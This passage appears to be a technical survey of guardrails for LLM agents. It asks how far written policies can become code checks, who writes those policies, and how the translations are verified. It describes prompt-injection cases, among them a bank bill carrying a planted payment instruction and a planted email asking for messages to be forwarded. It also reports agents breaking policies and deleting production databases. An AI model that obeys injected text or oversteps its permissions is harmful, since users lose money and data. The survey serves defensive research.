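They excluded purely informational sentences, as well as requirements that no agent behaviour could fulfil, which left 126 requirements. Code could enforce 93 of them, or 74 per cent: 42 of 51 for the airline, 17 of 18 for the car and 34 of 57 for the medical records. Simple checks were enough for 88 of the 93, and the other five, all medical, needed temporal logic or information flow control. API validation alone covered about two thirds of the 93.

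The medical policy lowers the total considerably. Without it, the share is 59 of 69, or 86 per cent, and the two remaining policies are the ones that did not come from a model. *PROBE* (2026), another flight-booking benchmark, has deterministic checks for 16 of its 20 policies, a similar share.

However, writing the checks for ten of the "enforceable" medical requirements required expert knowledge that the researchers lacked, such as the appropriate dosage units for each drug. A program can easily compare a unit with a list, but someone with medical training has to write the list.

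The requirements that resisted fell into four groups:

- Rules about manner, such as a medical assistant's duty to remain neutral.
- Rules against making things up. The airline agent may give only information that came from the user or the tools.
- Rules about procedure in a conversation. When booking a flight, the agent should ask for the customer's details before the details of the trip.
- Rules that need common sense. The airline policy says, "Do not proactively offer compensation unless the user explicitly asks for it", and something has to interpret what counts as asking.

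Most of these rules concern what the agent says to the user, so there is often no tool call to check.

### Violations and task success

The researchers also ran the three agents with and without the checks. In the runs without them, the same code recorded violations but didn't block the calls. In the last row of the table, the users tried to manipulate the agent into breaking a rule, so the researchers didn't measure task success.

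| Tasks | Model | Runs with a violation, no checks | Tasks completed, no checks | Tasks completed, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| airline (50) | GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| airline (50) | GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| car (100) | GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| medical (300) | GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |
| medical, adversarial (50) | GPT-5 | 62% | – | – |

The agents often broke the policy even though their instructions contained all of it. The newer model broke it less, but one in five airline runs contained a violation that a few lines of code would have stopped. Violations also rose when the medical agent had two general tools for web requests instead of eight specific ones, reaching 39 per cent on the ordinary tasks and 78 per cent on the adversarial ones.

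Violations were certain to fall to zero with the checks switched on, because the same code defined a violation and blocked it. That result excludes the 33 requirements that no check could enforce and the ten medical ones that nobody had the knowledge to code.

The more informative result is that task success rose with guardrails in every comparison, although many engineers expect them to get in an agent's way. The increase is statistically clear for the car and for the medical agent with the same eight tools. For the airline, it is 6 more tasks out of 50 with GPT-4o and 1 more with GPT-5, which could be chance. Hong and colleagues suggest that the error message helps a blocked agent by explaining the problem and giving it a chance to try something else.

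Other checks have done worse on the same airline benchmark. In *PolicyGuard*, Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026) tested ToolGuard, an earlier set of coded checks, and measured the share of tasks that an agent completed in all four attempts. With ToolGuard, this share rose from 46 to 52 per cent for GPT-5.4, but fell from 72 to 58 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 48 to 44 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Kang and colleagues attribute the losses to ToolGuard blocking legitimate changes to bookings.

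### Instructions to coding agents

The lower figure comes from a survey Zheng and colleagues did before designing ActPlane, their filter inside the operating system. From 64 popular software projects, they collected 84 files that tell coding agents how to work on the project, usually named CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md. They divided the files into 2,116 statements. Language models labelled the statements, and people checked a sample of 100.

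Of these statements, 1,361 were policies, meaning that they required, forbade or set conditions on something the agent might do. The rest were descriptions, such as "The backend uses Express with TypeScript." Zheng and colleagues sorted the policies by what a check would have to examine:

| What a check would have to examine | Share of policies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| the agent's reasoning or style of communication | 17% | "Always explain your reasoning before changes." |
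| the contents of a file | 38% | "Prefer const over let." |
| a single event | 29% | "Never push to main directly." |
| several events | 16% | "Run the full test suite before committing." |

Software could observe compliance with the 1,127 policies (83 per cent) in the last three groups. But a program can't enforce the rule about the test suite, for example, unless it is given the command that runs the tests. Only 26.4 per cent of the 1,127 policies named every command, path and pattern that a check would need. Another 64.2 per cent depended on facts about the project, and 9.4 per cent, such as "Do not update dependencies without approval," depended on the current task.

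So about 298 policies (26.4 per cent of 1,127) were both observable and self-contained, which is 22 per cent of all 1,361.

Most of those 298 self-contained policies concern the contents of files rather than actions. Of the 1,127 observable policies, 520 concern file contents and 607 concern events such as commands, file accesses and network connections. Zheng and colleagues report that 42 per cent of the content policies were self-contained, which is about 218. That leaves roughly 80 self-contained policies about events, or 6 per cent of all policies. Only 5 per cent of policies that span several events were self-contained, the lowest share of any type, so the policies that require a check to remember the most also tend to leave out the most detail.

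Many of these instructions, such as a preference for "const" over "let", aren't safety rules in the ordinary sense. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (Yan, 2026) looked only at rules whose violation could damage security or privacy. Yan used a language model to find 870 such rules in 481 public CLAUDE.md files and to compare them with the controls already built into Claude Code, such as a list of forbidden commands. Two security practitioners then labelled a sample without seeing the model's answers.

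By the strictest standard, only 4.4 per cent of the security rules had a matching control. A match had to cover the action, its target, any condition and any required approval, without blocking many safe actions. Looser standards raised the share to as much as 16.6 per cent. "Do not run rails credentials" has a match because a setting can block that exact command. "Never commit secrets or tokens" has none because no built-in control checks the contents of a commit. Another rule allows "npm publish", which releases a software package to the public, only when cutting a release. It has no match either, because the available controls can forbid the command or ask about it every time, but can't detect when a release is being cut.

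Yan counted only controls that work without extra code. More than 4.4 per cent of these rules could become checks if programmers added code, such as a scanner that searches commits for passwords. Until someone adds that code, such a rule is only a request to the model, and Yan points out that the rule's author gets no sign of this from the file or the agent.

### Why 74 per cent and 22 per cent are compatible

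The two main figures measure different things for different kinds of rules. Hong and colleagues started from rules already stated in verifiable form, for agents with a small set of tools and a database. For example, if a rule mentions a flight that has already departed, the airline's database records the flight's status. Their 74 per cent is the share of rules that a programmer who knows the system could turn into code. Zheng and colleagues started from ordinary instructions, as programmers wrote them. Their 22 per cent is the share that a program could enforce from the text alone, before anyone has looked up the missing details.

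The 83 per cent of policies that software could observe is therefore the survey's closest figure to 74 per cent. Getting from 22 towards 83 per cent mostly requires filling in context, much of which is easy to find. Zheng and colleagues gave a coding agent each of the 607 policies about events, along with the project it came from, and for every policy the agent wrote a rule in ActPlane's language that compiled. A rule that compiles may still be wrong, but a policy with missing details can evidently still be turned into code.

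The share also depends on what data the check can read. Kang and colleagues used the same airline policy as Hong and colleagues and divided it into 43 requirements. A check could enforce 14 of them (33 per cent) using only the arguments of the call, and another 10 if it could also query the database, which brings the total to 56 per cent. The remaining 19 depended on the conversation with the customer. Hong and colleagues reached 82 per cent, but they divided the policy into 51 requirements, so the figures aren't exactly comparable.

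Hong and colleagues' figure is higher partly because they allowed changes to the agent's surroundings. The airline policy requires an explicit "yes" from the customer before any change to a booking. Kang and colleagues count this as a rule about the conversation, and *PROBE* used a language model to judge a similar rule during training. Hong and colleagues instead have the software ask the customer directly. The filter then receives a recorded answer, so nobody has to decide whether a reply like "sure, sounds fine I guess" counts as consent.

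The share of rules that can become checks also depends on the language the checks are written in. *Brain API* (2026) tested a simple language, in which each rule compares one field with one value, on 49 real governance policies. The language could express 3 of them. Most of the others were about lists, such as a requirement that every program in a deployment come from an approved source. With ways to say "all" and "any" and some new comparisons added, the language could express 28 of the same 49.

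The coding surveys also suggest that the zero out of 55 may partly reflect how general benchmarks are designed. Claude Code is a general-purpose agent, yet programmers often write verifiable rules for it. "Never push to main directly" is as easy to check as any rule in the airline policy. Programmers can write such rules because they know their project's branches and commands, while the designer of a general benchmark has no particular project in mind. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that benchmarks may reflect researchers' interests more than the needs of companies that use agents. A general-purpose agent working in one project can therefore have many checkable rules, although they won't cover everything it could do from a command line.

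### A vague rule or a precise substitute

When a program can't check a rule, the rule's author can sometimes replace it with one that a program can check. Hong and colleagues give the example of the airline's compensation rule. Instead of applying the condition "unless the user explicitly asks for it", a filter could block the compensation tool until the customer's reply exactly matches the word "compensation".

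They call this version weaker but more precise. It is weaker because the original rule forbids the agent from bringing up compensation, while the substitute controls only the payment. The agent could tell a customer, "Just reply 'compensation' and I'll send you a voucher", and the filter would let the voucher through. In other cases the substitute is too strict. A customer who writes "I want something back for the night I spent at the airport" has clearly asked for compensation, but the filter would block the payment. If it requires an exact match, it would even block payment to a customer who writes "I'd like compensation, please".

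Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on what a violation would cost, and other rules in the policy limit that cost. According to Kang and colleagues' list, only customers with silver or gold status, travel insurance or a business-class ticket qualify for compensation. The amount is $100 per passenger for a cancelled flight and $50 for a delayed one. Code can look up who qualifies and cap the amount. With those checks in place, an unprompted offer to a family of four costs the airline at most $400. The airline might reasonably leave the vague rule to the model and accept an occasional unnecessary voucher.

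A crude rule can be the better choice for payments from a bank account. On AgentDojo's simulated bank, *NOMOS* tested a rule that lets the agent pay only people whom the user has named or who appear in the transaction history. In 288 tests with injected instructions, no money reached the attacker's account. The rule also blocked payment of a legitimate bill, because the account number appeared only in the bill itself. In 8 tests, the agent sent an injected payment to someone already in the history, which the rule permits. A bank could probably tolerate both errors, because the customer can approve the bill by hand and a payment to a known recipient is easier to trace than one to a stranger.

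A precise substitute can also be stricter than the original rule. In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) turned the enforceable parts of three customer-service policies into 45 formal rules, two of which were stricter than the written text. In their tests, the system stopped 1,702 calls, including 164 that would have passed without the two stricter rules. Some of those 164 may have complied with the company's written policy. Hong and colleagues also mention a stronger version of the booking procedure, in which one agent collects the customer's details and then hands over to a second agent for the trip. This would enforce the order of the steps but require a redesign of the system.

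Vagueness can also be useful. In *Escaping the Agreement Trap*, O'Herlihy and Català (2026) studied moderation on Reddit, a discussion site where volunteers apply each community's rules. A language model reviewed the same 37,286 decisions under three versions of the rules that varied in detail. With more detail, the share of decisions where the rules could also have supported the opposite outcome fell by 10.8 percentage points. But O'Herlihy and Català, who work at Reddit, argue that some of this ambiguity is deliberate, because it lets moderators deal with situations nobody foresaw, while very specific rules can create loopholes.

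The law handles the same problem by combining vague and precise rules. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes how government agencies turn vague statutes into precise regulations. The statutes stay in force above those regulations. An airline could likewise keep the sentence about compensation in the agent's instructions and add the checks on eligibility and amount in code. The instruction would still discourage the model from volunteering compensation, and the code would limit the damage when it did.

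*ContextCov* (Sharma, 2026) describes a tool for coding agents that treats precise and vague rules differently. For example, the instruction file for Microsoft's code editor, VS Code, forbids the command "npm run compile", and the tool blocks it. The file also forbids one component from using another's stored settings just to change that other component. Checking this rule requires understanding what the code is for, so a language model reviews the change, and it only issues a warning because it may be mistaken. Sharma adds that some instructions are too ambiguous to enforce reliably unless their author explains what they mean.

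Some vague rules don't need a check at the moment of action. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) proposes testing each rule on whether software can observe the event in time, whether the rule is clear enough to automate, and whether stopping the action would reduce the risk without defeating the task. A rule that fails may work better as an audit or as a decision for a person. The airline could find the unprompted offers by reading the transcripts behind each week's vouchers. The loss would be small and the airline could correct the agent's instructions afterwards, but a weekly audit would have been too late to protect PocketOS's database.

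## Who writes the policy, and how reliably does it become code?

A filter's rules could come from the agent's developers, a company with a policy document, the user whose request starts the task, the agent itself, or an end user who sets limits in advance. Developers know the agent's tools but not the tasks it will be given. Few users could write a Cedar rule for their task, even though they know what it involves. Language models increasingly translate the rules from English into code, and they make mistakes too.

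In commercial agents, people still set most of the limits. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, surveyed 59 papers, 26 security plugins and 21 agent products as of April 2026. The table shows how many papers and products used each kind of safeguard:

| Safeguard | Papers | Products (of 21) |
|---|---|---|
| limits on folders, networks and tools, set in advance | 4 | 16 |
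| approval of single actions while the agent works | 5 | 15 |
| written policies | 13 | 14 |
| labels for trusted and untrusted data | 8 | 0 |
| automatic comparison of each action with the user's request | 5 | 0 |

The survey doesn't record who wrote the safeguards it counts, but a person sets the limits in all three kinds that products use. No product had the safeguard in the last row, which comes closest to a policy derived from the user's request. Not all 14 products with written policies enforce them in code, because the category includes instruction files such as CLAUDE.md, which only the model reads.

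### Developers

Developers know what each tool does, but they write their rules before anyone has asked the agent for anything. In *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) compare agents with phone apps. An app usually has one purpose, so its developer can choose suitable permissions from Android's list, and others can examine the code to see whether the app needs them. A general-purpose agent has no specific purpose until a user makes a request, and it has no fixed program to examine. A developer's rule for send_money therefore has to work both when the user asks the agent to issue a refund and when the user asks it to summarize the inbox.

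One solution is to predict what users will want. *Secure and Efficient Access Control Framework for Computer-Use Agents via Context Space* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes CSAgent, a system in which developers and a language model list the likely purposes of each function in advance, with separate conditions for each. For example, a rule for deleting files may check the file's path if the user named the file, or check that a backup exists if the user wants a general clean-up. When a request arrives, a model matches it to a purpose, and code checks the conditions. On three benchmarks, CSAgent stopped more than 99 per cent of attacks and lowered task performance by about 9 per cent.

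Rules prepared in advance are also the same for everyone, so developers can correct them over time. Policies that a model writes on demand can differ each time. Gong and colleagues had a model write policies for the same functions several times at its lowest randomness setting, and the average similarity was 0.76, where 1 means identical. The policies were more alike in structure (0.91) than in meaning (0.60).

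Developers can also forget a rule. *ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) applied one policy to 20 scenarios as logical rules, as an ordinary program with risk scores, and through a language model. With the complete policy, all three judged every scenario correctly. Accuracy fell substantially when the researchers left out some rules, including those about combinations of actions, such as reading sensitive data and then using the network. In this small test, the completeness of the rules mattered more than the kind of software that applied them.

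### Company policy documents

Business and legal experts usually write a company's policies. They know which refunds the company permits, but not which function issues a refund or what its arguments are called. *NOMOS* measures what goes wrong when a language model makes this connection. Its compiler has four passes:

1. **Parse.** A program divides the policy document into clauses.
2. **Extract.** A language model turns each clause into candidate rules. It may only choose a condition from a fixed list, such as "the cabin is basic economy", and the tools to block while that condition holds. The compiler repeats this pass five times.
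3. **Resolve.** A program checks each candidate against the descriptions of the tools, then repairs or rejects the faulty ones. It also drops rules that appear in only a minority of the five runs.
4. **Materialise.** A program writes out the surviving rules, each with the clause it came from.

For every new kind of business, a person still has to write the list of conditions and the code that tests each one. The model matches policy clauses to conditions and tools. For example, it turned "Basic economy flights cannot be modified" into a rule that blocks the flight-change tool if the booking is in basic economy.

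The researchers compiled the airline and retail policies of the customer-service benchmark τ²-Bench with a model of 26 billion parameters. Many candidates named real tools but could not work as written:

| Defect in the candidate rule | Airline (79 candidates) | Retail (53 candidates) |
|---|---|---|
| blocks the tools needed to satisfy it | 0 | 4 |
| requires the customer's approval for tools that only look things up | 5 | 0 |
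| tests an argument that the tool doesn't have | 8 | 1 |
| waits for something that no tool can do | 5 | 0 |
| covers every tool, with no way to narrow it | 11 | 2 |
| total | 29 (36.7%) | 7 (13.2%) |

The login rule in the first row would have done the most damage. Under the retail policy, the agent must begin by identifying the customer by email address, or by name and postcode. The model turned this into a rule that blocks all tools until the customer has logged in. But the only way to log in is through two of those tools, which look up the customer by email or by name, so no customer could have got past the first step.

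A person reading the policy would be very unlikely to make this mistake, because the clause obviously assumes that the lookup is possible. A program can find the mistake without understanding the clause, using only a table of which tools satisfy which conditions. It repairs the rule by removing the two lookup tools from it. The check examines one rule at a time, so two rules can still block each other's tools.

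After the repairs, the vote and the merging of duplicates, 10 airline rules and 5 retail rules remained. In a separate test without any checks, the compiler produced 14 airline rules, 8 of which could not work, and 5 retail rules, 3 of which could not work. A much larger commercial model made two of the same kinds of error, so even a better translator needs the checks.

#### Rules that work but are wrong

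A rule can pass all these checks and still have the wrong meaning. A telecom policy required the agent to check that a bill was overdue before sending a payment request. The compiler instead produced a rule that blocks payment requests when a bill is overdue.

The researchers found this error by replaying recordings of an agent that had worked without a filter. In runs where the agent completed its task, the rule would have blocked 47 of 49 payment requests. This method can test a rule only on recorded actions, and it can show that a rule blocks too much but not that it blocks too little.

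With the compiled rules in place, policy violations fell from 66.3 to 2.6 per cent of the calls that changed a booking or other data in the airline tasks, and from 30.8 to 6.9 per cent in retail. The 66.3 per cent depends partly on how one reads the airline policy, which requires the customer's "yes" before any change. The researchers counted a violation whenever one "yes" served for two changes. If one "yes" can cover several announced changes, the airline rate without the rules is 36.8 per cent, and the rate with them is still 2.6.

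The filtered airline agent also made fewer changes, 116 instead of 353, because the filter refused 226 attempts. Making fewer changes could by itself reduce violations. But the agent completed the task without a violation in 47.6 per cent of runs, up from 32.4 per cent, so the filter did more than stop it from working.

The researchers counted violations with a second set of 16 airline rules, which they wrote by hand. This avoids grading the compiled rules against themselves, but the two sets share at least one mistake. The airline forbids changes to the flights in a basic economy booking but allows cabin upgrades, and the same tool handles both. The compiled rule and the hand-written rule both block the tool entirely. When the researchers replayed the unfiltered recordings, the hand-written set matched all 228 of the compiled rules' refusals. A separate review of a sample found that at least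 four of those refusals blocked upgrades that the policy permits.

The agent did no better with the hand-written rules, completing 42.8 per cent of airline tasks with them and 47.6 per cent with the compiled ones. However, the compiler extracted candidate rules from only six of the policy's eight sections, and nothing alerts the company when the compiler misses a clause.

### The user's request

The user's request gives the purpose of the task, which developers and companies can't know in advance. In an example from Christodorescu and colleagues, a user of GitLab, a site for managing software projects, asks a browser agent to comment on issue 745 that the work is done. The ideal policy lets the agent only open that issue and write in its comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, the agent should lose its permission to write. But by then the agent has read text from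 outsiders, so a model with the same history can no longer safely write the new policy. Clearing the history would solve this, but it would also remove context that the agent may need.

*Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) proposed Conseca, a system from Google in which a separate model writes a new policy for each request. This model receives the request, the tools' documentation and information that the developer considers safe from tampering, such as the user's name and the date. It writes the policy before the agent starts and never reads the emails and files that the agent will process. Ordinary code then checks each proposed action against the policy.

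In the paper's example, Alice asks her assistant to answer urgent work emails. The resulting policy allows send_email only if the sender is Alice, the recipient has an address at work.com and the subject contains "urgent". It forbids delete_email altogether. Each entry includes a reason in plain English, so Alice can review the policy before the agent starts.

Tsai and Bagdasarian tested a prototype on 20 office tasks and compared it with two fixed policies:

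| Policy | Tasks completed (average of 5 trials) |
|---|---|
| none | 14.0 |
| fixed, forbids only deletion | 12.2 |
| fixed, forbids every change | 0.0 |
| Conseca | 12.0 |

Conseca's evaluation also included a planted email from an employee who wanted all messages about urgent security problems forwarded to him. Without a policy, the agent forwarded them even when the user had only asked it to sort the inbox. Conseca blocked the forwarding in every task except one, in which the user had told the agent to do what urgent emails asked. A fixed rule about forwarding would have been wrong either for that task or for the others.

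#### Is this circular?

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Conseca assumes its policy generator is safe, although the generator is itself a language model. Wang and colleagues similarly argue that if hidden instructions can take over the agent, they can also take over the model judge that guards it.

Isolating the generator addresses much of this concern. The generator never receives the emails the agent reads, so an attacker can't influence it through them, whereas a judge that reads the agent's history also reads the attacker's text. The generator also has a narrower job than a judge, because it writes one short policy that a person can inspect and makes no decisions once the agent is running.

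The isolation works only if the trusted context is safe. The prototype trusts email addresses and file names, and Tsai and Bagdasarian note that an email address can be long enough to contain instructions. An attacker could also try to put instructions in the name of an attachment.

Even a perfectly isolated generator can make mistakes, because it has to guess what the user wants and what is socially acceptable. It can also write faulty patterns. For example, a pattern that only searches for "@work.com" also accepts the address bob@work.com.example.net. The English reason next to the pattern could still be correct, so a user who reads only the reasons would approve the policy.

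*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* also notes that a hijacked agent could predict what the policy allows and combine permitted actions into a harmful sequence. Conseca checks actions one at a time, so an agent with permission to send one email can send a thousand. Sapien's rules about sequences address this problem, but they don't help when the request lacks a fact the rule depends on.

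### "Pay the bill"

In one task in AgentDojo's simulated bank, the user asks the agent to pay the bill in the file "bill-december-2023.txt". The account number is only in the file. In the attacked version, the file also contains a message, written as if from the user, that tells the agent to send money to another account first. *NOMOS* describes a run in which the agent obeyed the message and proposed a payment of 50 to the attacker, with the subject "Spotify Premium".

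NOMOS blocked this payment because its rule permits only recipients named by the user or found in the transaction history, but the same rule also blocks payment of the real bill.

Progent, an earlier system, has a model write rules about tools and arguments from the user's request, much as Conseca does. Such a rule can't name the right recipient here, because the request doesn't. If it leaves the recipient open, the two approaches fail in opposite ways:

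| Allowed recipients | Real bill | Attacker's message |
|---|---|---|
| any, because the request names none | paid | paid |
| only those the user named or who appear in the history | blocked | blocked |

Neither rule distinguishes the two payments, because neither author knows which account belongs to the biller. A bank could add that fact by keeping a register of verified billers. It could also show Alice the account number and ask her to confirm it, but this would help only if she checked it against a source such as an earlier bill.

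The NOMOS researchers ran both systems on the banking tasks with the same 26-billion-parameter model as the agent. That model also wrote Progent's policies.

| Filter | Successful attacks | Tasks completed under attack | Tasks completed, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 46.5% | 64.9% | 79.2% |
| Progent | 5.6% | 52.1% | 62.5% |
| NOMOS | 0.0% | 67.4% | 70.8% |

Of the 16 attacks that succeeded against Progent, 12 were in two tasks where the agent had to pay a bill. The other 4 were in refund tasks, where the recipient's account was in the transaction history but not in the request.

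This comparison probably favours NOMOS. Progent's developers reported a 1.0 per cent attack rate with model-written policies across AgentDojo, and completed tasks fell by only 3 percentage points. AgentDojo has no written policy for its bank, so the NOMOS researchers wrote one and revised it after seeing how it affected the ordinary tasks. With only 16 user tasks, the difference between the two systems in the last column could also be due to chance.

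A rule against recipients the user didn't name blocks more legitimate work when the agent's job is mostly to act on what it reads. Under similar rules, the completion rate on AgentDojo's travel tasks when there was no attack fell from 75 to 70 per cent. On the tasks in Slack, a workplace chat service, it fell from 90.5 to 14.3 per cent. A typical Slack task is to summarise an article that a colleague posted and send the summary to someone. The user doesn't give the article's address, so the filter treats it like a link from an attacker.

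### The agent itself

The agent has more information than any other possible author of the policy. By the time it proposes a payment, it has read the bill, the inbox and the transaction history. It has also read anything an attacker put in them, so an attacker could get an agent with full control of its own rules to add the attacker's account to the list of permitted recipients.

Existing systems therefore limit what the agent may write in the policy, or when. In Progent, the model updates the policy during a task. A later version uses a solver, a program that solves logical problems, to determine whether an update narrows or expands the agent's permissions. An update that only narrows them can stop useful work but can't enable a theft.

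*VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to an agent that writes its own rules. The paper describes prompting the agent's model to write both the code for an action and the conditions that the code must meet. In the system they built, the model writes the rules before the agent starts work, using a description of the agent and a security request in English. It then asks the user about anything ambiguous. If no user is available, it chooses the most plausible interpretation without a person checking what the rules mean.

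An agent's past failures can also be a source of new rules. In *ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026), a model proposes rules based on tool specifications and records of ordinary tasks and successful attacks. A solver searches for any case in which the proposed rules would violate a list of safety requirements, and administrators confirm the rules before they take effect. The solver covers every case that the system's fixed set of data fields can describe, but it can't detect a requirement missing from the list or a fact that no field records.

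### End users

End users know best what they want, and some of their rules are easy to enforce. Wang and colleagues give the example of a rule that lets an agent read only files in the folder "/project". Code can check every file access against this rule, while a model judge would have to work out whether a file is relevant to the task.

Most users can't write more complicated rules in a formal language, so products ask them to approve actions instead. A single programming task can produce dozens of these requests. Wang and colleagues compare this with browser security warnings, where users click past more than 90 per cent without reading them. Choosing "always allow" avoids the interruptions, but each choice permanently widens what the agent may do, and no product in the survey has a systematic way to narrow it again.

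Limits set in advance can be too wide. In July 2025, Replit's programming agent deleted a production database, which Wang and colleagues trace to settings that gave the agent write access to live systems during a development task. As in the PocketOS case, the permissions were far broader than the job required.

### What a check on the translation proves

Someone has to check the code generated from a policy, no matter who wrote the policy. Suppose an airline allows cancellations within 24 hours of booking, but a model misreads this as within 24 hours of departure. Developers could check for the error using tests, a mathematical proof or an analysis of the rules' logic, but none of these compares the code with what the airline intended.

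#### Generated tests

*Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows* (Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues, 2025) describes the ToolGuard checks that Kang and colleagues later tested. A model first matches each part of the policy to the tools it concerns and writes example requests, some that comply with the policy and some that violate it. It then turns these examples into tests and writes guard code for each tool, revising the code until it passes the tests or the attempts run out.

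The check tests the code only against the model's own examples. If the model misreads the 24-hour rule, its examples will probably contain the same error, and the wrong code will pass.

Zwerdling and colleagues wrote 61 tests by hand to measure the quality of the code independently. The fully automatic system passed 75 per cent of them on average, and 82 per cent when people had assigned the policy's clauses to the tools. Many of the failures came from code that crashed on permitted requests, which would block legitimate work.

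Even so, the guards raised the agent's success rate on a single attempt from 45.0 to 68.5 per cent across 22 tasks in which the customer asks for something the policy forbids.

Tests also can't reveal a clause that the model overlooked, because nobody wrote a test for it. Even the model best at finding relevant passages missed about a fifth of them. Zwerdling and colleagues therefore provide a screen that shows an expert which parts of the policy document no rule covers. They point out that removing an irrelevant passage is easier for an expert than finding a missing one.

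#### Proof against constraints

VeriGuard goes further and proves that the code meets its constraints for every possible input. The constraints have the form of a Hoare triple:

```
{precondition} program {postcondition}
```

If the precondition is true when the program starts, the program must finish with the postcondition true. For the airline, the precondition could be that the booking time is no later than the current time, and the postcondition could be that the program returns "allow" only if the two times are at most 24 hours apart. A verifier called Nagini either proves that the program meets this requirement or reports an error, which the model uses to revise the code or the constraints.

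The proof shows only that the code satisfies the constraints, which a model also wrote. If the constraints mistakenly refer to the departure time, Nagini will prove that the code enforces the wrong rule. Miculicich and colleagues say that the soundness of the result depends on the user confirming that the constraints express the user's intent.

The proof also assumes that the program receives the right inputs. While the agent runs, another model reads its messages and fills in those inputs. In an example from the system's instructions, the text mentions alex@example.com and a person named Dona Jhonson. The expected output lists dona@example.com as the second recipient, although that address doesn't appear in the text. A proved rule about recipients would then check an address the model had guessed.

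In tests with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, VeriGuard reduced the attack success rate from 51.9 per cent to zero. A model judge with the same information also reached zero, but the agent completed only 40.2 per cent of its tasks with the judge, compared with 63.3 per cent with VeriGuard. When the researchers added VeriGuard's stages one by one, the attack success rate reached zero before they added the proof stage, so this benchmark can't show how much security the proof adds.

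#### Logical analysis of Cedar rules

Autoformalisation means translating ordinary language into formal statements that a machine can check. In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) use it to translate policies into Cedar, the AWS language whose guarantees rest on theorem provers. One model writes the rules, and Cedar's tools check their syntax, whether they match the descriptions of the agent's tools, and whether any rules contradict each other or can never have an effect. A model judge then compares the rules with the original text.

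The first check compares a rule with the tool descriptions and the other rules. It would reject a rule that refers to a field called "booking_date" if the tool has no such field, but it would pass a rule about departure times because that rule contradicts neither. Only the judge compares meanings, and no proof supports its verdict.

Mondl and colleagues applied the system to Hong and colleagues' 88-rule medical records policy. They added some rules that were missing from the policy text, which a model had copied from Hong and colleagues' code. They then replayed recorded runs of the medical agent and counted how many the Cedar rules would have blocked.

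On the ordinary tasks, the rules blocked 94 to 100 per cent of the runs in which the agent tried to change a record. Two rules fired 416 times each, one requiring confirmation before every change and the other requiring the agent to restate which patient it is dealing with.

Mondl and colleagues take the high block rate as evidence that their rules cover more of the policy than the 23 rules Hong and colleagues coded by hand. That may be true, since an agent that never asks for confirmation violates the policy. But they didn't measure whether an agent could still do its job under these rules, and a filter that blocked every change to a medical record would have scored 100 per cent.

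## Does filtering only move the difficulty into writing the specification?

Mondl and colleagues' rules blocked nearly every change to a medical record despite Cedar's guarantees, which cover how the engine applies rules, not whether the rules are good. Similarly, for other filters, a proof that a filter enforces a policy shows that it blocks every action the policy forbids, but not that the policy forbids harmful actions. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues for enforcement outside the model, but acknowledges that enforcing a policy doesn't establish that the policy captures what users intended.

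Deciding what counts as harm is difficult for a model in the middle of a task, and it is still difficult for someone writing the specification beforehand. A sceptic could therefore conclude that filters leave the hard part unsolved. Whether that is right depends on what writing a specification involves, which software engineers have described precisely.

### Requirements, specifications and assumptions

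Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson developed this account in the 1990s, and University of Waterloo's *Terminology* reproduces its definitions. A requirement describes the world as the customer would like it to be because of the machine. A specification describes behaviour that a programmer can implement directly. A domain assumption describes how the world behaves with or without the machine. They have to fit together like this:

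```
W, S ⊢ R
```

W is the set of domain assumptions, S is the specification, and R is the requirement. The symbol ⊢ means that R follows logically from W and S together.

In *Deriving Specifications from Requirements*, Jackson and Zave (1995) work through the example of a coin-operated turnstile at a zoo. The requirement is that entries never exceed payments. The software receives a signal when someone inserts a coin or pushes the barrier, and it can lock and unlock the barrier. It receives no signal when someone enters, so it can't apply the requirement directly.

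The solution relies on two facts about the turnstile. Nobody can push the barrier while it is locked, and each visitor must push it and enter before the next can push. Entries therefore never exceed pushes. The software can keep pushes from exceeding coins by locking the barrier whenever the two counts are equal, as long as the lock engages before the next visitor can push. That instruction is a specification. If a visitor climbs over the barrier, the requirement fails because W is wrong, even though the software followed the specification.

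Jackson and Zave give three rules that a requirement must satisfy to count as a specification. It may mention only events that the machine shares with the world, it may constrain only events that the machine controls, and its conditions may depend only on the past. The second and third rules resemble the conditions for enforceable policies given by Schneider and by Basin and colleagues. The first rule concerns the semantic gap. If the turnstile sent the same signal for a push and a coin, the software couldn't distinguish them, although a person standing at the gate could.

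### "No theft from Alice's account"

Suppose the requirement R is that the agent never moves money out of Alice's account unless she wants that payment. The filter's specification S could be to allow send_money only if the bank has recorded a confirmation of the same recipient and amount, and to accept each confirmation only once. R follows from S only with several assumptions about the world:

| Statement | Basis | How it could be false |
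|---|---|---|
| The filter follows S | proof about its code | the proof tool has a bug |
| The agent can move money only through send_money | assumption | the agent also has a browser and can use the bank's website |
| The bank pays exactly what the call states, once | assumption | the bank's server repeats a request after a network fault |
| Every recorded confirmation came from Alice | assumption | the agent can press the confirmation button itself |
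| Alice confirms only payments she wants | assumption | she trusts a forged invoice, or confirms without reading |

If all five statements are true, the argument works. Any money the agent moves must have gone through send_money, so the filter must have found a matching confirmation. Alice gave that confirmation, she wanted the payment, and the bank paid what she confirmed. A theorem prover could check both this reasoning and the filter's code, but neither proof can show that the four assumptions are true, because those assumptions are about banks and people. While the agent runs, the filter only checks that a call matches an unused record.

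R may also be the wrong requirement, because a filter that blocks every payment satisfies it. The zoo has the same problem, so Jackson and Zave add a second requirement, that anyone who has paid should be able to enter. No software could guarantee this, because a police cordon might keep visitors out, so they require only that the machine not prevent paid visitors from entering. Alice's bank would need a similar requirement for legitimate payments.

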